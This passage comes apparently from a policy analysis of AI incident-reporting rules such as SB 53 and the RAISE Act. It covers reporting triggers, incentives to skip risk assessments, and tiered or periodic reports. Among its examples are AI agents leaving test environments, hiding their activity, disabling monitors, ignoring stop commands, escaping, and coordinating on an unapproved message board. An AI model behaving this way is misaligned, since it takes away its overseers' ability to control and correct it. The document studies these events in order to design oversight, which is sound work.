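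Banking is a closer match for part of the problem. Under the international banking rules known as Basel II, data on near misses is an input to a bank's risk management. Regulators could use this data only after banks had agreed on categories of events and reported them consistently. AI developers haven't reached that stage, so early reports would be hard to compare. That may be a reason to start collecting them, since companies and officials can learn which categories work only by trying some.

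US public companies must disclose a computer breach if it is material to investors. Courts have decided many cases about what "material" means in this context, but none about what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means, so an AI developer has much less guidance.

State data breach laws are a better precedent for stolen model weights, because they generally require notice even if no one has lost money yet. Copying weights is likewise a discrete event, and the damage may come much later. Under SB 53, however, a developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. The comparison is less useful for loss of control, which can range from a model ignoring a stop command for two seconds to a model attacking another company.

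These precedents show that regulators can run a system with early triggers, but they provide less evidence on whether the reports are worth the effort. Gomez and colleagues use the older regimes as models for design and give no figures on how many reports each one produces, what they cost or how often they prevented harm. Legislators therefore can't rely on the aviation or banking precedents to settle whether early AI reports would be useful.

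### The reward for assessing less

Arnold and Llerena identify a problem that can arise under either kind of definition. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets minimum requirements for those assessments, the company benefits from skipping them or doing them badly.

Suppose a thorough assessment costs $200,000 and has a 20 percent chance of finding a catastrophic risk. If reporting that risk would cost the company $5 million in delays and outside scrutiny, the reporting duty raises the expected cost of the assessment sixfold, to $1.2 million. A company that cares about safety might pay anyway, and finding a flaw early could save it from a lawsuit later. But a competitor that skips the assessment avoids that expected cost and can truthfully say that it found nothing.

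SB 53's internal-use summaries have this weakness, since they cover only the assessments a developer has made. The developer's framework must include some promise to assess internal use, but the developer writes the framework and could promise very little. Illinois's auditors won't judge whether such promises are adequate.

A broader definition could make this problem worse, because more kinds of findings would lead to a report. A trigger based on actual injury avoids part of the problem, since people get hurt whether or not the company ran an assessment. But it gives a developer whose weights have been stolen another reason not to investigate, because the developer has no duty to report until it discovers that someone was hurt.

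The most direct solution is to require the assessments themselves. The EU's Code of Practice requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four risks. A state could require less, such as a quarterly test of whether a developer's most capable internal model can disable its monitoring. The careless competitor would then have to pay for the test too. It could still run the test badly, so this approach depends on someone outside the company checking the work.

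### Designs between narrow and broad

Several designs would let a state learn about more events without treating each of them as a catastrophe.

**Tiered duties.** Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a quick report would interfere with handling an incident, the law could require a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has resolved the incident or officials request one. This would also address the trade groups' complaint that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. California already lets developers amend their reports, but the first report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A notice limited to what happened and when would be easier to write during an emergency.

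**Confidential periodic reports.** For events that don't need a quick response, a developer could report every few months. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that a regular schedule saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release. The reports could be anonymous and combine many events, so that no company suffers for finding its own problems. But with so few frontier developers, a reader might easily guess which company had reported 80 escapes.

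California's internal-use summaries are already periodic and confidential. The trade groups objected that reporting every three months was unnecessary and that Cal OES would become a target for criminals and foreign governments. These objections and Reason Foundation's warning about routine filings suggest asking developers for less text and more numbers. A developer could state how many times its agents left a test environment, hid their activity or switched off a monitor. Officials could see whether the numbers were rising, and anyone who stole the reports would learn little about how to repeat the behavior.

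Secrecy also has drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts helped explain the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had published the basic facts. They also criticize state laws that limit the sharing of internal-use assessments, which might be most useful to federal security officials. One compromise would be to keep individual reports confidential and publish industry-wide totals.

**Rules that an agency can update.** New York regulators can write rules, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Reason Foundation says fixed compute thresholds go out of date because training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only an eighth as many in four years, and a developer could build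 an equally capable model without falling under the law.

The severity figures don't go out of date in the same way, because 50 deaths will be as serious in four years as they are now. Deciding how many deaths count as a catastrophe is also a value judgment that elected legislators should make. The list of warning signs is better suited to agency rules, since nobody in 2025 had reason to include an unapproved message board shared by 1,200 agents. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency a narrow power to refine what developers report. They expect some events to become less important once officials understand them, so the agency could also use that power to drop categories that had produced only false alarms.
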